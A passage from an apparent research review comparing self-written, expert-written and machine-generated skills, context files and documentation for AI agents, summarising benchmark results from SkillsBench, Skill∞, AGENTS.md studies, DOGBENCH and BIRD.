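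When the solver did use a skill, it could repeat an error that the skill presented as fact. One task asked for the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill falsely stated, as a "critical gotcha", that the coordinates were in millimetres, and it included a script to convert them. Both solvers ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, although every other step was correct. The expert-written skill warned against this assumption.

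However, Li and colleagues changed the checking program ten days after these runs to also accept answers based on millimetres. The writer's reading of the task was therefore defensible, and the original checking program caused some of the zero scores. The case is still good evidence that a solver will follow a firm statement in a skill without checking it, but it is weaker evidence that the writer was careless.

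The clearest success for a self-written skill was due to leakage. On a task about stopping a web page's layout from shifting, Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and never with the expert-written one. The skill's creator had worked in the test environment. The skill named the faulty components and listed each page element that the checking program would inspect, so it was close to an answer key for that one page.

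The audit doesn't explain why the Codex and Gemini combinations had the largest drops. If their solvers ignored the skills, they should have scored about the same as agents without any. Writing the skills can't have used up the solvers' time either, because the creators worked in advance. Perhaps solvers read the skills more often in the hundreds of unaudited runs, or the runs differed in some way that the study doesn't record. The audit covered only twelve trajectories, picked for their extreme results, so it can't settle the question.

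One known difference for Claude Code was the effort setting, which was "max" with self-written skills and "high" without skills. More effort would normally help, so this probably doesn't explain the lower score, although it might have made the creator take up more of each trial.

The averages therefore show that this way of producing and supplying skills made agents perform worse. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the skills, because they combine skills that nobody read, skills that the creator never finished, and skills that the solver read and followed. Li and colleagues accept this in the later version, but in the February version they had concluded more broadly that models can't reliably write the procedural knowledge they benefit from reading.

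### One general skill for each kind of work

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, put the full text of the skills into the input so that they could not go unread. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, for cleaning data, querying databases, analysing statistics and writing structured reports. It could research these subjects first, but it was not shown results from agents using the skills, and nobody edited what it wrote. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks, 14 for each skill, with one reply per attempt and no tools.

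Huang also tested the skills with parts removed, and with an added sentence telling the model to follow the task if the two conflicted. As a control, Huang gave models an unrelated guide to setting up office supplies, in the same format as the full skill and almost exactly as long.

| Text placed before the task | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3 |
| Full skill | 67.5 |
| Steps only | 67.5 |
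| Steps and worked examples | 68.5 |
| Steps and reference notes | 67.3 |
| Full skill, with the task taking priority | 68.7 |
| Unrelated guide | 66.9 |

None of these differences is statistically reliable. The full skill scored 0.6 points higher than the office guide, with a 95 percent interval from −2.2 to 3.4, so its advice about data helped very little. It also made the input about 4.5 times as long. Irrelevant text didn't help either, although it did in some of the memory systems described earlier.

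General advice sometimes conflicted with the task. One task required filling in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The skill's reference notes recommended filling in missing numbers with the previous value and missing text with "UNKNOWN" in capitals. Models that saw these notes followed them and failed. Across all data-cleaning tasks, the full skill lowered the pass rate from 57.1 to 50.8 percent. But the office guide also lowered it, to 52.4 percent, so bad advice can't fully explain the drop.

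The test wasn't very sensitive. Without a skill, models already passed 28 of the tasks more than 80 percent of the time and another 11 less than 30 percent of the time. On the 17 tasks in between, the full skill's effect was −2.6 points, with an interval from −11.1 to 5.2. The test also didn't include an expert-written skill, so it's unclear whether good advice would have raised the scores. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

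Even so, the result makes sense, because a general guide to returns wouldn't contain the shop's own rules. Huang suggests that narrower skills and feedback from running code would work better, and the remaining studies gave their writer agents both.

### Skills based on a successful attempt

In MUSE-Autoskill, a system from ByteDance, an agent first attempts a task without skills. If it succeeds, it turns the trajectory into a skill, runs the skill to check it, and repairs it if the check fails. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with Codex's and Claude Code's own ways of creating skills on 75 SkillsBench tasks, with five runs per task and GPT-5.5 as the model in every harness.

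| Harness | No skills | Self-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 46.95 | 53.42 | 59.67 |
| Codex | 44.80 | 47.52 | 57.58 |
| Claude Code | 42.43 | 44.27 | 56.15 |

These are average scores in percent. Self-written skills helped in all three harnesses, but expert-written ones helped more. MUSE-Autoskill produced skills for only 47 of the 75 tasks, and Lin and colleagues scored the other 28 as zero in the self-written condition. On the 47 tasks, the agent scored 85.24 percent with its own skills, 81.17 percent with the expert-written ones and 74.92 percent with none.

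The averages reveal what was different about the other 28 tasks. Without skills, the 47 tasks contribute 0.7492 × 47/75 to the overall score, which is 46.95 percent, or all of it. The agent must therefore have scored zero on the remaining 28. With expert-written skills, it scored

(0.5967 × 75 − 0.8117 × 47) / 28 ≈ 0.24

or about 24 percent on those tasks. So the agent could write skills only for tasks that it could already do some of the time. There, its skills made success more reliable, and they may have been slightly better than the experts'. The experts' skills also enabled it to do tasks that it had never managed alone.

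The agent's skills had a large advantage, though, because the test repeated the same task on which the agent had succeeded. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the gains. They read all 50 skill packages and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run. Such details help when the same task is repeated, but may not help with a similar one.

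One skill lowered the success rate even on its own task, which was to control the temperature in a simulated building. The agent succeeded in 80 percent of runs without a skill and 20 percent with it. The skill described a way of calibrating the controller that had worked once, but small random variations in the simulation sometimes made it fail. As with the lucky outcomes described earlier, a single success didn't show that the method was reliable.

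The skills from MUSE-Autoskill also helped in another harness, Hermes. Using the same model, Hermes scored 59.0 percent on the 47 tasks without skills, 64.3 percent with expert-written skills and 82.8 percent with MUSE-Autoskill's. The benefit therefore came from the skill files and not from MUSE-Autoskill's own software, though the files may have helped because they contained information specific to those tasks.

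On SkillLearnBench, a second benchmark with 100 test cases, self-written skills helped much less than expert-written ones. The agent MUSE-Autoskill solved 43 cases without skills, 48 with its own and 72 with the expert-written ones. It attempted each case only once per condition, so the gain of five cases from its own skills may be due to chance, but the benefit of expert-written skills is clear.

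### Practice tasks with tests and answers

It is fairer to test a skill on a different task from the one it was written for. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 83 SkillsBench tasks. Each task has a training version with different data and file names but the same test format and form of output. SkillEvolver writes the skill using the training version, and other agents then use the skill on the original task.

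In each of two rounds, four agents attempt the training version with deliberately different strategies. The writer agent compares the successful and failed attempts and edits the skill. It can also look at the training version's tests, and at its reference solution if something is still unclear. An auditor in a separate session then looks for problems such as file names copied from the training data. In the second round, the four agents can use the new skill, so the writer can see whether they open it and where it misleads them.

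With Claude Opus 4.6, agents passed 29.9 percent of runs without skills, 43.6 percent with expert-written skills and 56.9 percent with SkillEvolver's. With the skills SkillEvolver produced after one round, they passed 48.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues also adapted Anthropic's skill-creator to use the same training materials, including the tests and reference solutions. In that version, models judged the practice attempts in place of the real tests, and agents using the resulting skills passed 33.9 percent of runs.

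This suggests that test results from agents using the skill are more useful than reading the answers. But on tasks that agents could already do, the adapted skill-creator's skills lowered the pass rate from 94 to 45 percent, so it may have had other faults.

In one of SkillEvolver's planning tasks, the first version of the skill was correct, but agents didn't load it and every run failed. In the second round, SkillEvolver changed only the short description agents use to decide when to open the skill, and every run passed. A low score for a self-written skill can therefore easily come from a problem with its description.

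The other case involved filling in forms. The training version used a medical form, where boxes the instructions didn't mention should be left empty. The test used a legal form, where some such boxes needed a "no". Agents passed all four runs without a skill but failed all five with one. The second round used the same medical form, so it only reinforced the mistake.

### Improving the method as well as the skill

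Skill∞, from October 2026, uses the same training tasks but also lets the agent revise its method for writing skills. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, call the written method a "meta-skill". It starts out as instructions for six steps, which a "meta agent" follows:

1. Read the record of earlier versions of the skill.
2. Have agents attempt the training tasks with the current version, and work out why they failed.
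3. Write one or two new versions, each with a prediction and a result that would refute it.
4. Run a tool that scores the new versions on a validation set.
5. Ask a reviewer in a separate session to reject versions that change nothing important, that agents never load or that are unusable.
6. Choose the best version and either continue from it or stop.

The meta agent can write at most four new versions of each skill. It starts from a template that names the task but contains no useful knowledge about it.

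Because the meta-skill is itself a skill, the meta agent can improve it with the same six steps. To score a meta-skill m, the system uses it to write skills for a set Q of practice cases and measures how much they improve:

score(m) = (1/|Q|) · Σ [S(final skill) − S(starting skill)]

S is the average success rate with a skill, and the sum runs over the cases in Q. The system tries up to four new versions of the meta-skill, then uses the best one to write skills for all 83 tasks.

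In one of these revisions, the meta agent noticed that it had accepted two new versions of a skill in a row although agents still failed for the same reason. It added a rule that, if a new version ties with the old one, the agent should accept it only when the trajectory shows progress on the failure it was supposed to fix. This raised the meta-skill's score from 0.55 to 0.83. The rule also changed what the agent did when writing the final skills. It accepted 54 percent of tied versions with the revised meta-skill, compared with 83 percent with the original.

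Tao and colleagues tested every method with the Codex harness and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which also wrote the skills.

| Skills | Runs passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Self-generated just before the task | 42.9 |
| Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0 |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5 |
| Skill∞ without self-improvement | 55.9 |
| Expert-written | 56.4 |
| Skill∞ | 60.7 |

The agent again scored slightly lower with skills it wrote without feedback than with no skills. Before any self-improvement, Skill∞ with the original meta-skill nearly matched the expert-written skills and had already achieved 10.4 points of its 15.2-point gain over no skills. SkillEvolver no longer outperformed the expert-written skills with this model.

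The 4.3-point lead of Skill∞ over the expert-written skills is less secure than its lead over no skills. About 3.1 points of it come from the benchmark's five mathematics tasks, on which Skill∞ passed 92 percent of runs and the expert-written skills passed 40 percent. The expert-written skills did better in cybersecurity, science and finance. However, Skill∞ also scored higher with GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5 against 61.2 percent) and in the OpenCode harness (56.9 against 53.3 percent), which makes pure chance a less likely explanation for its lead.

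Self-written and expert-written skills seem to contain different knowledge. On tasks that the agent never solved alone but solved in at least 40 percent of runs with expert-written skills, it averaged 58.5 percent with the experts' skills, 29.2 percent with Skill∞ and 1.5 percent with skills written without feedback. On 19 tasks that the agent never solved alone or with expert-written skills, it reached 30.5 percent with Skill∞. These groups exaggerate the contrast because Tao and colleagues defined them by how well the agent had done with expert-written skills.

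### Whether the feedback gives away the test

Skill∞'s writer sees far more than the writers in SkillsBench did. The meta-skill instructs the agent to read the complete training tasks, including their tests and reference solutions. In the kettle shop example, the writer would get a practice email about a faulty toaster, with the correct reply and the marking scheme, and the reader would then be tested on the kettle email. The writer would never see the kettle email, but it would learn what a good reply has to contain.

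One of the resulting skills exports the parts of a 3D scene. The agent failed every test run with the starting template and passed all five with the final skill. The training tests showed that the separate parts were correct but the combined files were not, and the reference solution showed which parts belonged together and which coordinates to use. The final skill includes these rules and a script that does the whole export, so the reader agent mostly has to run it. The skill is good for a company that exports such scenes every day, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent could write instructions without a worked answer.

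The validation set may also have overlapped with the test set. SkillEvolver's developers use "validation" for the 83 benchmark tasks themselves. Tao and colleagues choose between versions by their validation scores but don't define the validation set. If it included the benchmark tasks, the system would have picked its skills partly by their test results. Tao and colleagues do describe the 83 tasks as test tasks, so this may only be a difference in terminology.

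A smaller overlap affects the test of self-improvement. One of the cases used to revise the meta-skill was a 3D scene export, which seems to come from the same SkillsBench task or its training version. The meta-skill contains a general method and no facts about 3D scenes, so the overlap probably didn't add much to the 4.8-point gain. But that gain is small enough that repeating the whole process might give a different result.

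Skill∞ is therefore strong evidence that an agent with good feedback can write skills about as useful as those people supplied. Its agent had tests and solutions for closely related tasks, while the benchmark's contributors had to write skills for a whole class of tasks without including answers to any particular one. But the contributors could use what they knew from their work, so neither had a clear overall advantage.

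### Stronger and weaker models

Expert-written skills can make up for a weaker model. In the February version of SkillsBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7 percent of runs with expert-written skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 passed 22.0 percent without skills. Skills that the models wrote for themselves had no such effect. Haiku passed 11.0 percent of runs both with its own skills and with none, and the largest gain was 1.4 points, for Claude Opus 4.6.

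But weaker models don't always gain more from expert-written skills. In the later version, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest pass rate without skills and also gained the least (from 16.0 to 20.1 percent). GLM 5.1, a mid-ranking model, gained the most (from 32.7 to 58.4 percent), while the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 points. A very weak model may be unable to carry out the instructions, and a strong one may not need them. This doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate without skills and still gained 15.8 points in the same harness.

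The gain from expert-written skills depends partly on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points in Gemini CLI and 19.0 in OpenHands. Huang put the skills directly into the model's input and found no reliable benefit for small models, large models or models set to reason at length.

In most of these tests, the same model wrote and used the self-written skills, so a strong model could have done better because it wrote better skills or because it used them better. SkillOS used different models for the two roles, and skills written by Gemini 2.5 Pro did little for a weak model. A team that wants to save money by having a strong model write skills for a cheap one would need to test that pair.

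### The results side by side

The table shows average success rates in percent. For SkillsBench, the averages cover only the model and harness combinations that were tested under all three conditions. Rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ.

| Study | What the writer worked from | Feedback on the skill | No skills | Self-written | Expert-written |
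|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, February version | The task | None | 22.3 | 21.0 | 38.8 |
| Li and colleagues, later version | The task and its files | None from the solver | 41.9 | 31.6 | 62.8 |
| Huang | General research on the subject | None | 68.3 | 67.5 | Not tested |
| Lin and colleagues, MUSE-Autoskill on SkillsBench | A successful attempt at the same task | Trial runs, sometimes with tests that the agent wrote | 47.0 | 53.4 | 59.7 |
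| Zhang and colleagues, SkillEvolver | Attempts at a training version, with its tests and solution if needed | Test results from agents using the skill | 29.9 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| Tao and colleagues, skills written just before the task | The task | None | 45.5 | 42.9 | 56.4 |
| Tao and colleagues, Skill∞ | Attempts at training tasks, with their tests and solutions | Test results, validation scores and a reviewer | 45.5 | 60.7 | 56.4 |

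## Machine-written and human-written documentation for coding agents

A code repository is a hard test for self-written notes because the agent reading them can also read the code. The expert-written skills in SkillsBench often supplied something the agent could not easily work out. A note that only describes the code can save the agent work, but it adds no information, because of the information limit described earlier.

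Suppose the code for the returns form on the kettle shop's website accepts faulty goods for 45 days, but the rulebook gives customers 60. A writer agent that reads the code will accurately note the 45-day limit, which a coding agent could find itself with one search. Neither agent can learn from the code that the limit is a bug.

### Context files by models and by developers

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help agents fix bugs and add features. They used two sets of Python tasks from real projects and scored each attempt by running tests. The first set, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from 11 popular repositories without developer-written context files. They collected the second set, CTXBench, which has 138 tasks from 12 less-known repositories with developer-written context files.

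Each agent attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file it had generated using the command its maker recommends. On CTXBench, it also attempted each task once with the developers' own file. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark and context file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
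| SWE-bench Lite, none | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite, model-written | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| CTXBench, none | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| CTXBench, model-written | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
| CTXBench, developer-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

Model-written files lowered success in five of the eight comparisons, once by only 0.1 points, and had no significant overall effect on either benchmark. Developer-written files raised average success by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.21). They significantly outperformed model-written files, by 4.2 points (p = 0.038), a gap the paper reports as a relative difference of 7 percent. This was one of four significance tests, and four independent tests of nonexistent effects would produce at least one p-value this low about 14 percent of the time. The advantage of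 developer-written files is therefore plausible but not well established.

Model-written files raised the average cost of running the agents by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on CTXBench, and developer-written files raised it by about 19 percent. The agents did act on the files' contents, using the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when it appeared in the file and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the repository, but this extra work rarely turned a failure into a success.

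Context files didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps any agent took to find the right code, even though most of the model-written ones contained an overview of the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before each agent first touched a file that the real fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with context files because it searched for them and read them, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its input.

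In a further experiment on CTXBench, the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories after the agents had written their context files. Model-written files now improved results by 2.7 percent on average and did better than the developers' files. The agents that wrote the files had seen documentation that the agents using them could not open, so the files could contain information that was otherwise unavailable. The experiment left out Claude Code, and the paper reports no significance test, but the result suggests that a generated file is more useful in a repository with little documentation of its own.

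These benchmarks could miss some benefits of context files. Tests check whether the code works, but usually not whether it follows the project's conventions, which many developers write context files to explain. The CTXBench task descriptions, which an agent wrote, also contain precise specifications that leave less for a context file to add. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, the success rate without context files rose by about 14 points for GPT-5.2 and 17 for Qwen.

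Some studies have found benefits. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with a context file finished about 20 percent faster and produced about 20 percent fewer output tokens, so the effect on cost may depend on the files and the agent. In *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave machine-written documentation to SWE-Agent, an older coding agent. The best documentation method they tested raised the share of issues SWE-Agent solved by a relative 20 percent. SWE-Agent may have gained more than newer agents because it is worse at exploring a repository, but no study has tested this directly.

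### What a smaller study couldn't exclude

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) compared two newer agents on tasks from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted each task three times in three conditions: without a context file, with the developers' AGENTS.md in its prompt, and with a wiki it could consult on demand. In one repository, the wiki contained the same text as AGENTS.md. In the other two, it was machine-written and 10 to 18 times as long. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

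| Condition | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | Codex, GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Wiki on demand | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Khatri estimates that any real difference between conditions is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex, but these limits are probably too tight. On most tasks, an agent either always passed or always failed, so the results hardly varied and the statistical method produced a narrow range. In Khatri's simulation, the experiment detected a true difference of 30 points only 57 percent of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The study could therefore easily have missed a five- or ten-point increase in success from a context file, which would be well worth having.

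Khatri also read the attempts that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. In one case, the agent had to refresh login tokens before they expired, but it wrote code that retried after a login failed. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but it could also be missing knowledge, since one sentence about how the developers wanted tokens to work might have prevented it. The actual AGENTS.md didn't help. Codex failed this task in every condition, and Claude Code passed it twice in three attempts without the file and once with it.

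### What code does and what it should do

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested the value of stating the intended behaviour directly. One of their small programs controls access using a list of allow and deny rules. The existing function checks the rules in the order it receives them and applies the first one that matches. The intended policy, which nothing in the code reveals, is that the matching rule with the highest priority decides, and that a deny rule wins if priorities are equal.

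For example, one rule might allow staff to open the payroll file and another might deny contractors access. If a contractor on the staff asks for the file, both rules match.

| Priority | Order in the list | Existing function | Intended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The denial is higher | Allow, deny | Allowed | Denied |
| The denial is higher | Deny, allow | Denied | Denied |
| Equal | Allow, deny | Allowed | Denied |

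The existing function is reliable only if someone has already sorted the rules correctly. The agent had to add a function that follows the intended policy regardless of the order of the rules.

Arman and Molybog gave this task to Flash-lite, a small Gemini model, four times in each of three conditions. The model failed every time without documentation and every time with documentation from OpenWiki, a tool that writes repository documentation for coding agents. OpenWiki correctly described the program as processing rules in input order and ignoring priority, but the new function had to do the opposite. The model succeeded all four times when it was given a description of the intended policy.

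However, Arman and Molybog wrote that description by hand and knew the policy because they had invented it. OpenWiki had only the code, so no tool could have done much better. The test shows how much one missing sentence can matter, but it doesn't compare two ways of writing documentation from the same evidence. In another test, the same model got a description that only restated a 423-line file it could already read. The model succeeded in all three attempts with the description and in all three without it.

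The returns form has the same problem. An agent adding a page that shows customers their return deadline would copy the 45 days from the code, and accurate documentation of that code would make the mistake look official.

### Descriptions that can replace the code

Arman and Molybog also tried to improve machine-written descriptions automatically. One model describes a source file, and another rebuilds the file from the description alone. The original tests then run on the rebuilt code, and the share that pass is the description's fidelity. A third model repeatedly rewrites the describing model's prompt to raise

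score = mean fidelity − 0.1 · (mean length in words / 300)

The best prompt included a request for exact imports, constants, function signatures and error conditions. This prompt raised fidelity from 0.5 to 1.0 on two files not used in the optimisation.

These descriptions worked well when the agent couldn't see the file it had to fix. Across 11 such tasks, it passed an average of 8 percent of the tests with only the problem report, 21 percent with descriptions from the original prompt and 71 percent with the optimised ones. The benefit disappeared when the agent could read the file, as coding agents normally can. The table shows how many tasks it solved. The short descriptions were about 80 words long.

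| Task set and model | Tasks | Problem report only | With short description | With full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arman and Molybog's own set, Qwen 3.6 | 43 | 14 | – | 11 |
| Their Django tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| SWE-ContextBench, Django tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 15 | 16 | – |
| SWE-ContextBench Lite, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58 | 33 | 29 | – |

The optimisation was poorly suited to this purpose because it rewarded descriptions from which a model can rebuild a file. Such a description has to repeat nearly everything in the file, so it is redundant when the file is available. The optimised prompt includes an instruction to avoid "conceptual overviews, design rationale, or code comments", which could exclude the kind of statement that solved the access-policy task. Full descriptions also sometimes led agents to rewrite a whole file instead of making a small fix, which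 broke code that had worked.

The results give no sign that descriptions help, but they don't rule out a small benefit. Arman and Molybog argue that their setup could have detected a real benefit because records of related past tasks helped in a control experiment, but the control is too weak to support this. The records raised the number of tasks solved from 14 to 15 out of 29, and on the 58 tasks in the last row, the same kind of records led to three fewer solutions.

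Descriptions may still be useful when the code is too large to load. In one experiment, agents saw only selected parts of a file. For a 1,402-line file, the agent failed one test in every attempt without the description and solved the task in all three attempts with it. This was the only file with such a clear benefit.

### Errors in machine-written documentation

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that coding agents wrote documentation almost as often as they consulted it, at a ratio of 0.87 to 1. Mistakes in documentation may be worse than gaps. *Reversa* (2026) cites an experiment by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed models' understanding of code, while missing or incomplete documentation did not necessarily do so.

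*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 292 cases from open-source projects. In each case, the agent received the repository and either a code change or a report of a gap in the documentation. It had to update the documentation in 205 cases and leave it alone in the other 87. The best agent scored 47.3 out of 100 on a held-out part of the benchmark, where 100 means meeting every requirement. Some agents wrote far too much. GPT-5.5, for example, updated the documentation in 25 of the 35 held-out cases that needed no change.

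Liu and colleagues also audited 1,267 of the agents' documentation patches. They found invented content in only 6.1 percent, but 36.6 percent contained technical inaccuracies and 45.5 percent left out something the reader needed to finish the task. They then looked through the agents' trajectories for the causes. The table shows the three most common patterns, with hypothetical examples from the kettle shop.

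| What the agent did | Share of patches (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explained an interface without checking how people use it | 36.0 | Describes every field on the returns form, but not where customers find their order number |
| Missed the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption | 33.1 | Counts the returns period from the order date, without opening the function that calculates it |
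| Stopped looking after finding one suitable page | 30.1 | Updates the returns page but leaves the old period in the list of common questions |

Many inaccuracies were true statements that the agent had made too general. One patch said that Helm 4, a tool for installing software on clusters of computers, uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading. That is true for new installations, but software installed with Helm 3 keeps the old method unless the user switches. The patch stated the general claim at the start and this exception further down.

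An omission can also reinforce itself. Some agents searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing and concluded that the developers had left it out on purpose. They therefore wrote nothing about it, so the next agent would find the same gap.

The audit is good evidence that machine-written documentation often has defects, but it doesn't compare models with human writers, because the main results include no scores for human-written patches. Models wrote and applied the scoring criteria, although the scoring model agreed with human judgments on 93.9 percent of a sample of 330 criteria. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that builds documentation agents. The benchmark tests documentation for a product's users, and no agent in the study had to use it to do a task.

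### Official documentation as a control

If machine-written documentation doesn't help, the writing may be bad or the readers may not need documentation. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful control because it tests official documentation. Its agents sent commands to three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects and ERPNext for accounts and stock. Unlike coding agents, they couldn't read the source code of the platform they were working with, so they had more to gain from documentation. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the average cost per task across the three platforms.

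| Model and documentation | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | Overall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, none | 73.6 | 76.5 | 67.6 | 72.7 | $0.56 |
| Sonnet 4.6, official | 67.3 | 79.1 | 72.3 | 71.8 | $0.76 |
| Opus 4.6, none | 79.1 | 80.2 | 76.8 | 78.7 | $1.22 |
| Opus 4.6, official | 81.2 | 78.7 | 76.3 | 79.2 | $1.19 |

Official documentation made almost no difference to overall success. It raised Sonnet's cost by about a third, and on GitLab it made both models more expensive without a clear gain.

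Sonnet did worse with documentation on ServiceNow and better on ERPNext, although both differences are small enough to be chance. Bechard and colleagues compared the agent's runs and suggest that the organisation of the documentation mattered. Much of ServiceNow's documentation is written for people clicking through the website, and its technical pages list every command without saying which suits a common job. Each ERPNext page covers one kind of record and how to create it. But ERPNext is also less widely used, so the model may have known less about it from training, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

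### What is worth writing down

Bechard and colleagues also let Sonnet keep its own notes as it worked through the tasks. Success rose by 3.4 points on ServiceNow, 1.6 on GitLab and 5.3 on ERPNext. These gains are uncertain because the agent went through each platform only once, in a fixed order. The cost per task changed more, falling by 44 percent on ServiceNow and 24 percent on ERPNext. The notes mostly listed pitfalls and matched on-screen labels to the names used in commands. In one note, the agent recorded that an ERPNext setting called "so_required" does the opposite of what its name suggests. It had found these details by trial and error, and without the notes a later session would have had to repeat the work. On GitLab, which the model already seemed to know well, the agent wrote only two files and the cost rose slightly.

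A warning about something slow or expensive can also be worth including. In one of Khatri's repositories, AGENTS.md contained a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23 percent sooner. Khatri noticed this difference only after looking at the results, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of tasks. Codex took about as long with context as without it.

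General instructions about testing can raise costs, since agents tend to follow them even when the task doesn't require it. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing section from model-written context files, GPT-5.2's cost per CTXBench task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 without a significant change in success. They recommend leaving out model-written context files for now, and limiting human-written ones to necessary instructions that aren't already in the repository.

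For the kettle shop's website, a useful context file might have only three lines:

```
- The full test suite takes 25 minutes. After changing the
  returns form, run only the tests in tests/returns.
- In the courier's data, "date" means the day of dispatch,
  not the day of delivery.
- Faulty goods: 60 days from delivery (rulebook, page 12).
  If the code disagrees, the code is wrong.
```

A coding agent could write the first two lines after waiting for the tests and getting a delivery date wrong. It could write the third only if someone gave it the rulebook or told it the rule.

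## Self-written knowledge compared with retrieval and expert facts

A writer agent without the rulebook can still write down what its model learned in training, and researchers tested this kind of self-written knowledge first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, had GPT-3 write up to 20 short statements about each question. If the question was how many wings a penguin has, a good statement would mention that penguins are birds and that birds have two wings. A second model, usually a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, read the question with each statement in turn, and once with none. The system then chose the answer a with the highest value of

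maxₘ p(a | statement m, question)

which is the answer that the second model was most confident about after reading any one statement. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | No statements | GPT-3's statements | Retrieved text | What the retrieval supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense (numbers of everyday things) | 64.1 | 72.5 | 65.1 | Loosely related sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts |
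| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (true or false) | 70.2 | 73.0 | 73.3 | Google search snippets |
| QASC (school science) | 48.2 | 58.3 | 76.9 | The facts from which people wrote the question |

Self-written statements therefore did much better than poorly matched sources, about as well as a web search, and much worse than exactly the right facts. GPT-3 was also larger than T5, so its statements could contain information that T5 lacked. But the improvement didn't simply come from GPT-3's answers, because T5 with GPT-3's statements scored 78.0 percent on NumerSense's development questions, while T5 alone scored 67.5 percent and GPT-3 alone scored 60.5 percent.

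*Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022) extended the idea to whole passages that a model writes in place of search results. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) found that when a generated passage and a retrieved one conflicted, models tended to favour the generated one. Generated passages shared more words with the question. For Llama 2, one measure of this overlap was 0.19 for generated passages and 0.12 for retrieved ones of about the same length. Generated passages were also complete, whereas search systems often cut passages off mid-sentence.

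Those models are old, but the preference may persist, since Druck and Smith's model also cited its own articles far more often than other pages. Later work has revised the earlier findings more for notes written from memory. In SkillsBench and Skill∞, recent models gained nothing from writing down what they already knew before starting a task. Most newer systems instead let the writer consult sources such as a database, a set of documents or a record of past attempts.

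### Hints for database questions

Database questions make a good test because experts, agents and search can all supply the missing knowledge, and a program can check the answer. In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BIRD benchmark, which has 12,751 questions about 95 databases. Many questions come with a hint, called "evidence", which can be a formula, a fact about the field, a synonym or an explanation of a code in the data.

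Here is one example from BIRD, with shorter column names and a number conversion left out:

```
QUESTION  What is the highest "eligible free rate" among
          schools in Alameda County?

HINT      eligible free rate = free_meals / enrolled

QUERY     SELECT free_meals / enrolled
          FROM meal_programme
          WHERE county = 'Alameda'
          ORDER BY free_meals / enrolled DESC
          LIMIT 1
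```

Without the hint, a model has to work out that the rate concerns free school meals and which two columns to divide. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. In the original tests, GPT-4 answered 34.9 percent of the hidden test questions correctly without hints and 54.9 percent with them. Hints also raised people's accuracy, from 72.4 to 93.0 percent.

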